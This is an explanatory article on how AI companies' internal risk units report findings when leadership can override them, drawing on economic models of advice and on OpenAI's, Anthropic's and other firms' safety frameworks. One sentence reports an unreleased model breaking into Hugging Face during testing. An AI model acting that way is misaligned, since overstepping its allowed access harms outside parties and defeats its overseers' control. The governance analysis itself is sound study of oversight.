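# How escalation-only authority shapes what AI companies' internal risk units report

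## What escalation-only authority is

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. The people who run these tests and review the results work in risk units, which are teams or committees inside an organisation that test for, assess or review risk. Most risk units at AI companies cannot halt a training run or hold back a release. They report their findings to the company's leaders, who decide what to do.

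A risk unit has escalation-only authority when it can affect a decision only by reporting to someone who is free to refuse its advice. Internal auditors and compliance officers have worked under versions of this arrangement for decades. There is a sensible case for it, since the people who weigh a product's risks against its benefits are then the people who answer for both. But staff who know that a superior may refuse their advice have a reason to consider how it will be received. They may change what they flag, meaning what they report upward as needing a decision. They may also word their findings differently or keep them to themselves.

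### A scale of authority

Risk units differ a good deal in how close they stand to the decision. The table runs from the weakest position to the strongest.

| Position | What the risk unit can do | What leadership has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Study the risk, with no route to the decision | Nothing |
| Advice on request | Answer when someone asks | Nothing, unless it wants advice |
| Right to be heard | Put its view forward unasked, before the decision | Listen |
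| Recommendation with a written answer | Make a formal recommendation | Accept it, or record why not |
| Reversible stop authority | Halt the activity | Accept the halt, or get a named higher body to lift it |
| Final veto | Halt the activity for good | Comply |

A risk unit with escalation-only authority may give advice when asked, have a right to be heard, or make recommendations that receive a written answer. In each case, leadership can still override the unit, that is, proceed against its recommendation. Final vetoes are rare inside companies because a board can usually reverse what executives and their staff have done, and can replace them. Such vetoes mostly belong to outside bodies such as drug regulators.

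Moving up the scale mainly makes the unit harder to ignore. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, analysed something close to reversible stop authority, which they called contingent delegation. A subordinate acts without asking first, and the superior can reverse the act afterwards but loses something by doing so. If that loss is larger than the superior's stake in small matters but smaller than the stake in large ones, the superior lets the small matters stand and steps in only on the large ones.

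In their example the subordinate starts an activity and the superior stops it. The same reasoning applies to a risk unit that halts a release. Executives would lift the halt only if the delay were worse for them than going to the board and explaining themselves. A recommendation alone has almost no such deterrent, since executives can refuse it by carrying on as planned. Requiring them to reply in writing adds a small one, mostly the discomfort of leaving a signed refusal on file.

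### Formal and real authority

The scale ranks units by formal authority, which Aghion and Tirole define as the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over decisions, and someone else often holds it. Shareholders have limited control over their boards, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. This happens because a superior who knows little about a matter does better to follow a subordinate's recommendation than to guess, as long as their aims are not too far apart. An adviser whose recommendations leadership always follows therefore has real authority without formal authority.

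In the model, the superior learns the merits of the options with probability *E* and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the option she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she follows his recommendation, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the superior follows the subordinate's recommendation in 40% of cases and makes her own choice in 20%. In the remaining 40%, neither is informed and nothing goes ahead.

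That last outcome fits risk work badly, because at a company with a launch date, ignorance about a danger usually ends in a launch. The product team is also subordinate to the leadership, so leaders with no time to look into a dispute may rubber-stamp its plan and pass over the risk unit's objection. Aghion and Tirole show that superiors rubber-stamp more readily when a decision is more urgent. Frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models, is hurried. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an interval of roughly 110 days between major releases, based on 2024 figures. That pace favours whichever proposal goes ahead if nobody intervenes.

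Giving the subordinate the right to decide also makes him investigate harder. In the model, he keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − *E*) × *b*, where *E* is the probability that the superior knows the matter herself and *b* is what he gains from getting his way. He therefore investigates less when she is more likely to know enough to impose her own choice. The model concerns people who propose projects and may not apply to people who warn against them. If it does, escalation-only authority could reduce what a risk unit finds, before it writes any report.

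American prosecutors have to draw this distinction in practice when they judge whether a company's compliance department exists only for show. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which guides them, includes questions about whether compliance concerns have ever stopped a deal, changed it or brought it under closer scrutiny. It also covers the department's rank and pay, and whether senior managers attend its staff's meetings with directors.

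### The comparison functions and the three lines

AI companies' risk units are young, and most of the evidence about escalation-only authority comes from four older functions.

A chief risk officer is an executive who oversees the risks a whole company is taking. The role is most developed in banking, where regulators paid it much more attention after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. A compliance officer checks that the company follows the law and its own rules.

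An internal auditor examines whether the company's controls work, including those that risk and compliance staff operate, and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, wants the board to hire and fire the chief auditor and to meet with that person without management present. Even so, the auditor can only escalate concerns. Under the profession's current standards, as the accounting firm Baker Tilly summarises them, a chief auditor who concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates must take the matter to senior management. If senior management does not deal with it properly, the chief auditor must take it to the board.

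Inspectors general audit and investigate United States federal agencies from the inside. They report to both the agency's head and Congress, but they cannot order the agency to change what it does.

The IIA's three lines model, revised in 2020, is the usual way to classify such functions. The first line runs an activity and manages its risks. The second line oversees those risks by advising, monitoring and challenging the people who run the activity. The third line is internal audit, which checks both. Chief risk officers and compliance officers belong to the second line. Inspectors general are closest to the third line, and some organisations also place inspection and investigation there.

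The IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, a guide to the revision, allows a chief risk officer in the second line to report directly to the board, but still counts that officer as part of management. The institute's position paper says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described how the division would work at an AI company. Research leads and product managers form the first line, risk and legal staff the second, and internal audit the third. Evaluation teams are hard to place. Schuett observed that technical safety teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and advised companies against giving them second-line duties. An evaluation team in the research division that reports to the head of research is, in effect, doing second-line work while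 part of the first line.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign, contains a remedy for this. Under its model arrangement, the executive who supports and monitors the risk work must not also run research or product development, and a separate person, such as a head of internal audit, must give the board assurance, meaning evidence-backed confirmation that the risk controls are adequate. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers yet covers the adequacy of those controls. The companies commission outside tests of particular abilities and obtain security certificates, but their governance goes largely unexamined.

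The three lines of defence model is not guaranteed to reduce risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett could not find a high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. In a later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett recommended that these companies set up internal audit and warned that senior management can capture it.

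### One finding in five steps

A hypothetical case shows where a finding can get lost. A company has set a capability threshold for its models. This is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the company says it will require stronger safeguards. For cyberattacks, the threshold is success on 20 of 40 hacking tasks. A small evaluation team has two weeks to test a new model.

The choice of test affects what the team finds. A plain run with standard prompts gives 18 successes, or 45%. A further run, with better tools and more attempts at each task, gives 22, or 55%. Evaluators call this extra work elicitation because it tries to draw out the most that the model can do. If the team has no time for the further run, or senses that leadership won't welcome it, the team never gets the higher result, so nobody has hidden anything and there is no document to discover later.

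**Interpreting the result.** With 40 tasks, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true rate could be well below or well above the threshold. An analyst suspects that five of the tasks, all of which the model solved, were in its training data. Without them, the score is 17 out of 35, just under half. Dropping them may be right, but an analyst who dreads the argument that a 55% score will start has a reason to look for contaminated tasks that an analyst with a 45% score lacks. This uneven scrutiny makes the reported results less informative, even if each exclusion is sound.

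When a risk unit drafts a report, it frames the results through wording, emphasis, comparison and stated confidence. For example, "the model passed the threshold under strong elicitation" and "results lie near the threshold and depend on test conditions" can both be true of the same results. A busy executive would probably act on the blunt first sentence and might well skim past the careful second one. Earlier drafts tend to survive, which leaves some record of how the framing changed.

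An escalated report goes to a team lead, then to a head of safety, and may end up as one line on a launch-readiness slide. Anyone along the way can shorten it or hold it back until there is more data, by which time the model may have been released. The people at the top may not notice what is missing. Schuett collected criticisms of the three lines model, one of which is that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show. A risk committee that receives the slide has the same problem, because its members cannot tell from the slide that there were two runs.

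**Deciding.** Leadership can require the safeguards, override the finding or order another test. Information is lost at this stage if nobody records the reasons for the decision, or if the company's system card (the public report on testing and safeguards issued with a model) gives only the score of 17 out of 35. The evaluators also learn how reporting such a finding affects them, and they will remember it when they next choose a test.

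Companies that have signed the European code must give the EU's AI Office much of the information this chain could lose. Their reports must describe how evaluators ran and scored each relevant test and how they elicited the model's capabilities, and must include at least five random samples of each test's inputs and outputs. An outsider could use this material to check the company's interpretation of the results without relying on the report's wording. The material is less useful for detecting a run that never took place, although a thin account of the elicitation might lead an outsider to ask what was left out.

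### Observing what nobody reported

This subject is hard to study because a finding that nobody wrote up, unlike a rejected report, leaves no record.

Counting overrides does not solve the problem. Suppose the risk unit at company A objects to ten releases in a year and leadership overrides four of the objections, while the unit at company B objects once and gets its way. Company B looks healthier. It may be, if its developers bring forward only releases they expect the unit to accept, but its risk staff may instead have given up objecting. Aghion and Tirole wrote that anyone who measures real authority by how often superiors overrule subordinates has to correct for self-censorship by people who know a proposal will fail, but they did not say how. In a risk unit, self-censorship means withholding or weakening a finding because of the expected reaction, without having been told to. The prosecutors'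 question about stopped deals has the same flaw, because the answer will leave out deals that nobody dared to propose and concerns that nobody dared to raise.

Some kinds of evidence avoid this problem. In an experiment, the researcher knows what each participant knew and can tell when someone failed to report it. Random assignment can then show whether the power to refuse advice caused the failure to report. But experiments are artificial, because participants usually have little at stake and no career to protect.

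Anonymous surveys reach people whose careers are at stake. One of the European code's examples of how a company might show a healthy risk culture is an anonymous survey finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys depend on respondents trusting the anonymity and recognising when they have withheld something. The analyst who dropped five tasks for a respectable reason would probably not report having withheld anything.

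Official inquiries that can demand documents and question witnesses recover far more detail, including e-mails in which someone decided to wait. But governments mostly order these inquiries after disasters, so we learn from them how warnings failed in cases that ended badly, but little about how often staff kept quiet and nothing went wrong.

The most direct evidence on framing comes from comparing drafts with the final report, which shows which sentences were softened and sometimes who changed them. Outsiders seldom get access to the drafts. The comparison also depends on a candid first draft, and a writer who expects the edits may soften the first draft to begin with.

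## Who decides at the AI companies

Large AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for, what safeguards they will require and who makes the decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists accountability, meaning plans for internal and external oversight, among the features these frameworks share. The details vary a good deal. OpenAI's framework specifies who may reject whose advice and includes a clause to prevent its advisers from blocking a decision by delaying it.

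### OpenAI: from test result to recommendation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research). A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models at either threshold need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. If OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model, the framework requires it to halt further development.

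OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company.

The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or attempts by experts to misuse the model. It may weigh the quality of the tests as well as the scores. In the hypothetical case of the 40 hacking tasks, the company would argue at this stage about whether to drop the five suspect ones.

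If the model needs safeguards, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm could come about, what would prevent it, how well those measures work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, request further testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI expects the group to keep its proposals as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable, but it means that a member who thinks the company should abandon a launch has to explain why no smaller change would do.

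The group settles some matters itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework applies to a borderline model. It can also seek opinions from outside experts. This gives the group a good deal of control over the evidence, but leadership makes the final decision on every recommendation about safeguards or release.

### When the advisory group objects

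Appendix B of the framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI says this is meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, but leadership could also use it to drop a member who objected too often, by letting the term run out without having to give a reason.

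When the group is split, the chair makes any final decision needed. If four of seven members think the safeguards are inadequate, a chair who disagrees can still recommend deployment to leadership. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework does not require a vote count or a note of dissent, so leadership may never learn that most of the group opposed the launch.

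Two provisions at OpenAI limit delay. If a severe risk develops suddenly, the group can fast-track a report while its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. Advisers who cannot stop a project can often slow it down by asking for another test or meeting, but OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

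The framework does not require leadership to record why it rejected a recommendation, tell the board, or disclose the rejection publicly. Employees could still detect an override, because they can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, unless the material is highly sensitive, and compare it with what the company did. For major deployments, OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasoning, though it may redact or summarise this to protect safety or intellectual property.

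OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The framework does not require a public statement when OpenAI releases a model against the advisory group's recommendation.

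This places the group above a right to be heard on the scale of authority, and just below a recommendation with a written answer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an outside assessment of AI developers, urged OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group. That change would give the group reversible stop authority if the board could still reverse its decisions. The change would help less than it seems to if leadership still chose the group's members each year.

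The group may have more authority in practice than Appendix B suggests if busy executives nearly always follow its advice. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish how often they do.

The evaluators who run the tests are a step further down. Their results must reach the group of company leaders, which gives them a right to be heard there. But they have no guaranteed hearing with the chief executive, so they write for readers who then have to persuade someone else.

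### The board's committee and the release of Astra

The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI's board set up in May 2024, sits above leadership. OpenAI (2024) first described it as only making recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Peters, a reporter at The Verge, listed four members at the time, and Altman was not among them. Leadership was to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

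The 2025 framework describes a more passive role for the committee. It has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from leadership. Only the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. A rejected recommendation does not trigger a review, so the committee has to hear of a dispute some other way before it can look into it.

Press accounts make the committee sound stronger. UNB, a news agency that drew on an Associated Press interview with Kolter, wrote that the committee has the authority to halt the release of any model it considers unsafe. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra.

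Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which makes it a good test of that description. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that OpenAI believed the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later with its *Safety overview* (2026). Neither document mentions the advisory group or the committee, or identifies who approved the release more specifically than "we".

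The committee probably did have the final say in the sense that, with the board's support, it could have stopped a release that the chief executive wanted. But OpenAI's published rules do not require the committee's approval for a release, and it is unclear from the two announcements whether it voted on Astra or was only told about it. If every release needed the committee's approval, evaluators could expect directors to look at their findings each time, but if the committee only has the power to intervene, they can expect this only when a director decides to use that power.

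OpenAI does sometimes hold a model back. Later in September it chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (OpenAI, quoted in the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Outsiders can't easily tell whether leadership refused a release on its staff's advice or the committee forced the refusal.

On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the committee. While at OpenAI, he helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI in line with human interests. He has also advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A director with that background is better placed to notice when a briefing leaves out a test that evaluators would normally run.

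His formal position is narrower than some of the coverage implied. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, announced that he would be a full member of its board but a non-voting observer on the board of the company, OpenAI Group PBC.

Appendix B is also harder to apply because there are two boards. It dates from April 2025 and lets "the Board" of OpenAI reverse decisions. The committee now belongs to the Foundation's board, and the Foundation describes it as governing safety and security across all of OpenAI, including the company. That suggests the Foundation's directors hold the power to reverse decisions, but Appendix B does not specify which board it means.

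In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot verify a rejected recommendation that stays inside the company.

### What else changed at OpenAI in 2026

In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European code. The new document did not replace the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It refers readers back to Appendix B for the details of who decides on deployment.

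The May document adds a requirement for written justification. When OpenAI accepts the risks of a covered model, it must document why they are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate". The document also uses a lower threshold for harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

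This comes close to the written answer on the scale, but an executive could justify a release at length without mentioning that the advisory group had opposed it. Requiring the executive to state the group's recommendation and reply to it would close that gap and give the committee something to look for.

Under the May document, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's models in the European Union, also oversees those models' risks for EU purposes. OpenAI must present material changes to the document to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and publish them with reasons within 30 days. The older framework has a weaker process for changes. Under its Appendix B, the advisory group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. Executives can therefore rewrite the thresholds meant to constrain them, unless the board steps in.

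In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributed the decision to the finding that Astra might be at the Critical level and to an unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI kept using the existing categories in the meantime. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assesses the model against the High and Critical levels.

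Two later documents point towards a different procedure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

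In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage. For Astra, OpenAI had already introduced what it called a blocking alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, which it must pass before staff can use it.

A failed blocking test holds the model back without anyone having to object, whereas under the ordinary procedure the model moves on unless someone objects and wins the argument. But someone has to set the pass mark, and someone may be able to waive it. As long as Appendix B leaves all final decisions with leadership, leadership can override a blocking test, so the test is a strong default rather than stop authority.

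OpenAI also moved its risk staff within the hierarchy in July, when it merged its safety organisation into research. One report said it had disbanded its preparedness team, which works on the dangers the framework covers, but OpenAI denies this. Even on the company's account, the merger could affect how findings are reported. Under the framework, the advisory group works with the leader of the safety organisation. If that person now answers to the head of research, a finding that would delay a model goes first to an executive whose job is to build it. The European code's example arrangement keeps those two roles separate for this reason.

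### Anthropic: a risk officer who shares the decision

The most important post in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who makes sure the company designs and carries out the policy properly. Under version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, staff compiled a report on a model's capabilities, and the chief executive and the officer together made the final decision on whether the evidence was good enough to go ahead.

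If they chose to proceed, they first had to tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors, and in time a majority. The material sent to the board and the Trust included the report and any feedback from inside or outside the company. So a staff member who disagreed in writing had some assurance that directors would receive the objection before the company acted. OpenAI's Appendix B contains nothing comparable.

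Read literally, a joint decision also requires both people to agree, so the officer could block a release by withholding consent. It is less clear how independent that consent was. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Someone of that rank is hard for a chief executive to ignore, but also has a large stake in the research that the policy might hold up. An evaluator deciding how to word an unwelcome result would have reason to consider both the officer's influence and that stake.

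Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3 in February 2026, and an April amendment gave the Trust powers over external review. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits. It also urged the company to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and to reverse what it called a walk-back of its commitments to pause.

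Both criticisms concern how far a finding constrains leadership. If a company has promised to pause at a measurable threshold and an evaluator reports that a model has crossed it, leadership has to break the promise to carry on. Without the promise, leadership can weigh the report against other considerations. A vague threshold also weakens the report, because executives can dispute whether the model has reached it. A risk unit can therefore lose influence when a policy changes, even though its place in the organisation stays the same.

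### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

All five companies published frameworks or drafts in February 2025, and Google DeepMind and xAI revised theirs later that year. The February versions differ in who makes the final decision.

When a model reached one of Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, the company could make it generally available only after a corporate governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council, had judged the safety case adequate. On paper, these councils have more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because release requires their approval. Their power in practice depends on who sits on them and whether those members are also responsible for the product.

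At Microsoft, the executives responsible for the AI governance programme, or their delegates, made the final decision. They received the test documentation and a recommendation for deployment. Whoever drafted the recommendation had to argue that the safeguards were adequate and that the model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk, and had to fit any doubts into that argument. Worried evaluators would have more room to express their doubts if the format required the best case both for and against deployment.

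Amazon required its evaluation team to report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviewed the evaluations before deciding on release. The rule left the team little discretion over whether to flag such a result, and having three recipients made it harder for any one of them to suppress it. But the senior vice-president was still among the first to know, and the rule did not cover results just under the threshold.

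Meta had reviewers from several disciplines examine the remaining risk. A leadership team could then approve the model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. The draft from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, proposed assigning named "risk owners" to particular risks. A risk owner has a clear duty to deal with a risk, which is useful, but the title alone gives them no power over a release.

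OpenAI's and Anthropic's chains allow a closer comparison. The Anthropic column describes the version that the company replaced in February 2026.

| | OpenAI, Appendix B with the May 2026 additions | Anthropic, version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Staff who run the tests and compile the Capabilities Report | Staff who run the tests and compile a capability report |
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group, with the chair settling disagreements | Staff, through the report and written feedback |
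| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports | The board, some of whose members the Trust elects |
| Whether the company must record or disclose an override | No such duty, though it must document why it accepts a covered model's risks | Before going ahead, it had to send the decision, the report and any feedback to the board and the Trust |

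## What economic theory predicts about advice that can be refused

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied advice that the recipient can refuse. Their theories help to separate several reasons why a report might contain less than its writer knows, and those reasons call for different remedies. The theories assume that people work out every consequence of what they say, which real evaluators don't do.

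### Why leadership can't take exact reports at face value

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard theory. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not chooses a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. In an AI company, the sender is the risk unit, which knows how dangerous a new model is, and the receiver is the leadership, which decides how much caution to apply. Both want more caution for a more dangerous model, but the unit always wants somewhat more than leadership does, perhaps because it would share the blame for a disaster but gets little credit for a successful launch.

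Suppose danger and caution are both measured from 0 to 1. Leadership wants caution to equal the danger, and the unit wants 0.05 more than that. The unit finds a danger of 0.30. If leadership believed every report, the unit would report 0.35 and get the caution it wants. Leadership can foresee this and subtract 0.05 from each report, but then the unit does better to report 0.40. Whatever amount leadership subtracts, the unit gains by overstating the danger by 0.05 more than that amount, so no stable way of reporting lets leadership work out the exact danger.

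Vague reports can remain credible when exact ones cannot. If the unit can report only "low", "moderate" or "severe", it cannot exaggerate slightly. To go beyond "moderate" it has to say "severe", which may bring far more caution than even the unit wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender divides the range of danger into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the danger falls in. An equilibrium is a way of writing reports and a way of reading them that neither side could improve on by changing alone. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof but confirms the theorem.

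One equilibrium always has a single category. Leadership ignores the reports, so the unit has no reason to put anything useful in them, and leadership is therefore right to ignore them. Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel found that both sides do best on average in the equilibrium with the most categories their disagreement allows. A company could still get stuck with reports that leadership ignores, because neither side can fix this alone.

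### The standard case

In the usual worked example, every level of danger from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If *θ* is the danger and *a* is the level of caution, leadership's loss is (*a* − *θ*)² and the unit's loss is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is the unit's bias towards caution. Squaring the error makes one large mistake worse than several small ones that add up to the same size.

When leadership hears a category, its best choice is the category's midpoint. The cut between two categories must fall where the unit is indifferent between reporting one or the other. At a cut *t*, the unit wants caution of *t* + *b*, which must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower category has width *w* and the upper one has width *v*, the midpoints are *t* − *w*/2 and *t* + *v*/2, and the point halfway between them is *t* + (*v* − *w*)/4. Setting this equal to *t* + *b* gives *v* = *w* + 4*b*,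 so each category is wider than the one below it by four times the bias.

With *N* categories, these increases add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. The scale has length 1 and the lowest category needs some width, so the number of usable categories is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. When *b* = 0.05, the increases total 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so there are three categories, with widths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives a general formula that produces the same widths, with the *i*th cut at *i*/*N* + 2*bi*(*i* − *N*).

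| Bias *b* | Usable categories | Cuts | Caution that leadership chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 or 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.5 every time |

The widest category is always the most dangerous one, so leadership is least able to tell severe risks apart. With a bias of only 0.05, dangers of 0.5 and 0.95 lead to the same report and the same level of caution, 0.733, which is far too low for the worse case by the standards of both leadership and the unit. With a bias of 0.2, the unit can credibly tell leadership only whether the danger is below 0.1.

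The pattern reverses for an adviser that wants less caution than leadership does, such as a product team. Its reassurances are vague, but its admissions of danger are precise because leadership knows the team would rather not make them. For the same reason, leadership can believe a cautious risk unit that calls a model safe.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) cite laboratory experiments in which people convey less as their interests diverge from the receiver's, as the theory predicts, but often convey more than it allows. They then put eight AI models in the sender's role. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full disclosure), the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96, while the theory permits at most 0.18 to 0.53, depending on the sender's bias. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias, so a reader can recover the true value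 by subtracting the bias.

Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When told how many categories the theory predicts, the models built for step-by-step reasoning named a correct category in 20% to 99% of messages. This suggests they could be strategically vague but seldom were without a hint. An AI company that has a model draft its evaluation reports might therefore see less of this vagueness, at least until a person edits the draft.

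### Giving the unit the decision

Leadership could avoid the credibility problem by letting the unit decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this with leadership taking the unit's advice and making the decision itself. A unit that decides for itself chooses caution of *θ* + *b*, so leadership's loss is always *b*², assuming there is room for extra caution even at the top of the scale. If leadership decides, its expected loss is the sum of the cubed category widths, divided by 12.

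| Bias *b* | Leadership's expected loss with advice | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

At *b* = 0.05, leadership loses about six times as much if it keeps the decision than if it delegates to the unit. The square roots of the losses give a typical error of about 0.13 with advice and 0.05 with delegation. With advice, leadership corrects for the unit's bias, so its decisions are right on average, but they rest on much less information.

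Leadership does better to keep the decision once *b*² exceeds 1/12, the loss from deciding with no information, which happens at a bias of about 0.289. Between 0.25 and 0.289, the unit can't tell leadership anything, but delegating is still better than deciding without information. In Dessein's general result, leadership should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to leadership's uncertainty.

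Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes leadership worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against letting the risk unit nominally decide while the chief executive can refuse its decisions without consequences, but less so against reversible stop authority, where executives face some consequences for refusing.

The credibility problem also hurts the unit. Its expected loss with advice is leadership's loss plus *b*², or about 0.018 at a bias of 0.05. *On the Price of Transparency* explains that if the unit could commit in advance to a reporting rule, it would choose to tell the whole truth. Its loss would then fall to 0.0025. A company can offer its evaluators a similar commitment by fixing the tests, the scoring and the report format before anyone sees a result. OpenAI's preset scores partly achieve this, though its advisory group can still argue about what a score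 means.

### When the decision is yes or no

Dessein's comparison suits decisions that come in degrees, such as how strong a safeguard should be or how many customers get access. A release is often closer to a yes-or-no choice, for which the case for delegation is much weaker. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied an adviser who leans towards approving projects, such as a loan officer whose pay depends on completed loans. If the boss has no information of her own and the adviser's bias is small, she follows every recommendation, so advice and delegation lead to the same decisions.

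The same reasoning applies to a risk unit that leans towards refusal. Suppose leadership would hold back a model if its danger exceeded 0.5, while the unit would do so above 0.45 and advises accordingly. Leadership knows that it would disagree with a few of the unit's warnings, but it follows them all because the average danger behind a warning is 0.725. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the unit has real authority over releases without any formal authority.

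This stops working when leadership and the unit have very different bars for holding back a model. If leadership's bar is a danger of 0.9 and the unit's is 0.6, the average danger behind a warning is 0.8. Leadership then launches despite the warning if its loss grows in proportion to the distance from its bar. The unit would like to reserve its warning for dangers above 0.9, where leadership would listen, but once leadership heeded the warning, the unit would also give it at 0.7.

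Advice works better than delegation when leadership has its own information about the same question. Garfagnini and colleagues found that the boss should then overrule the adviser when her own evidence is very strong either way and follow him when it is middling. They also cite work by Ottaviani in which advice beats delegation because the boss is unsure how biased the adviser is. An AI company's chief executive may well be unsure whether a worried evaluator is careful or alarmist.

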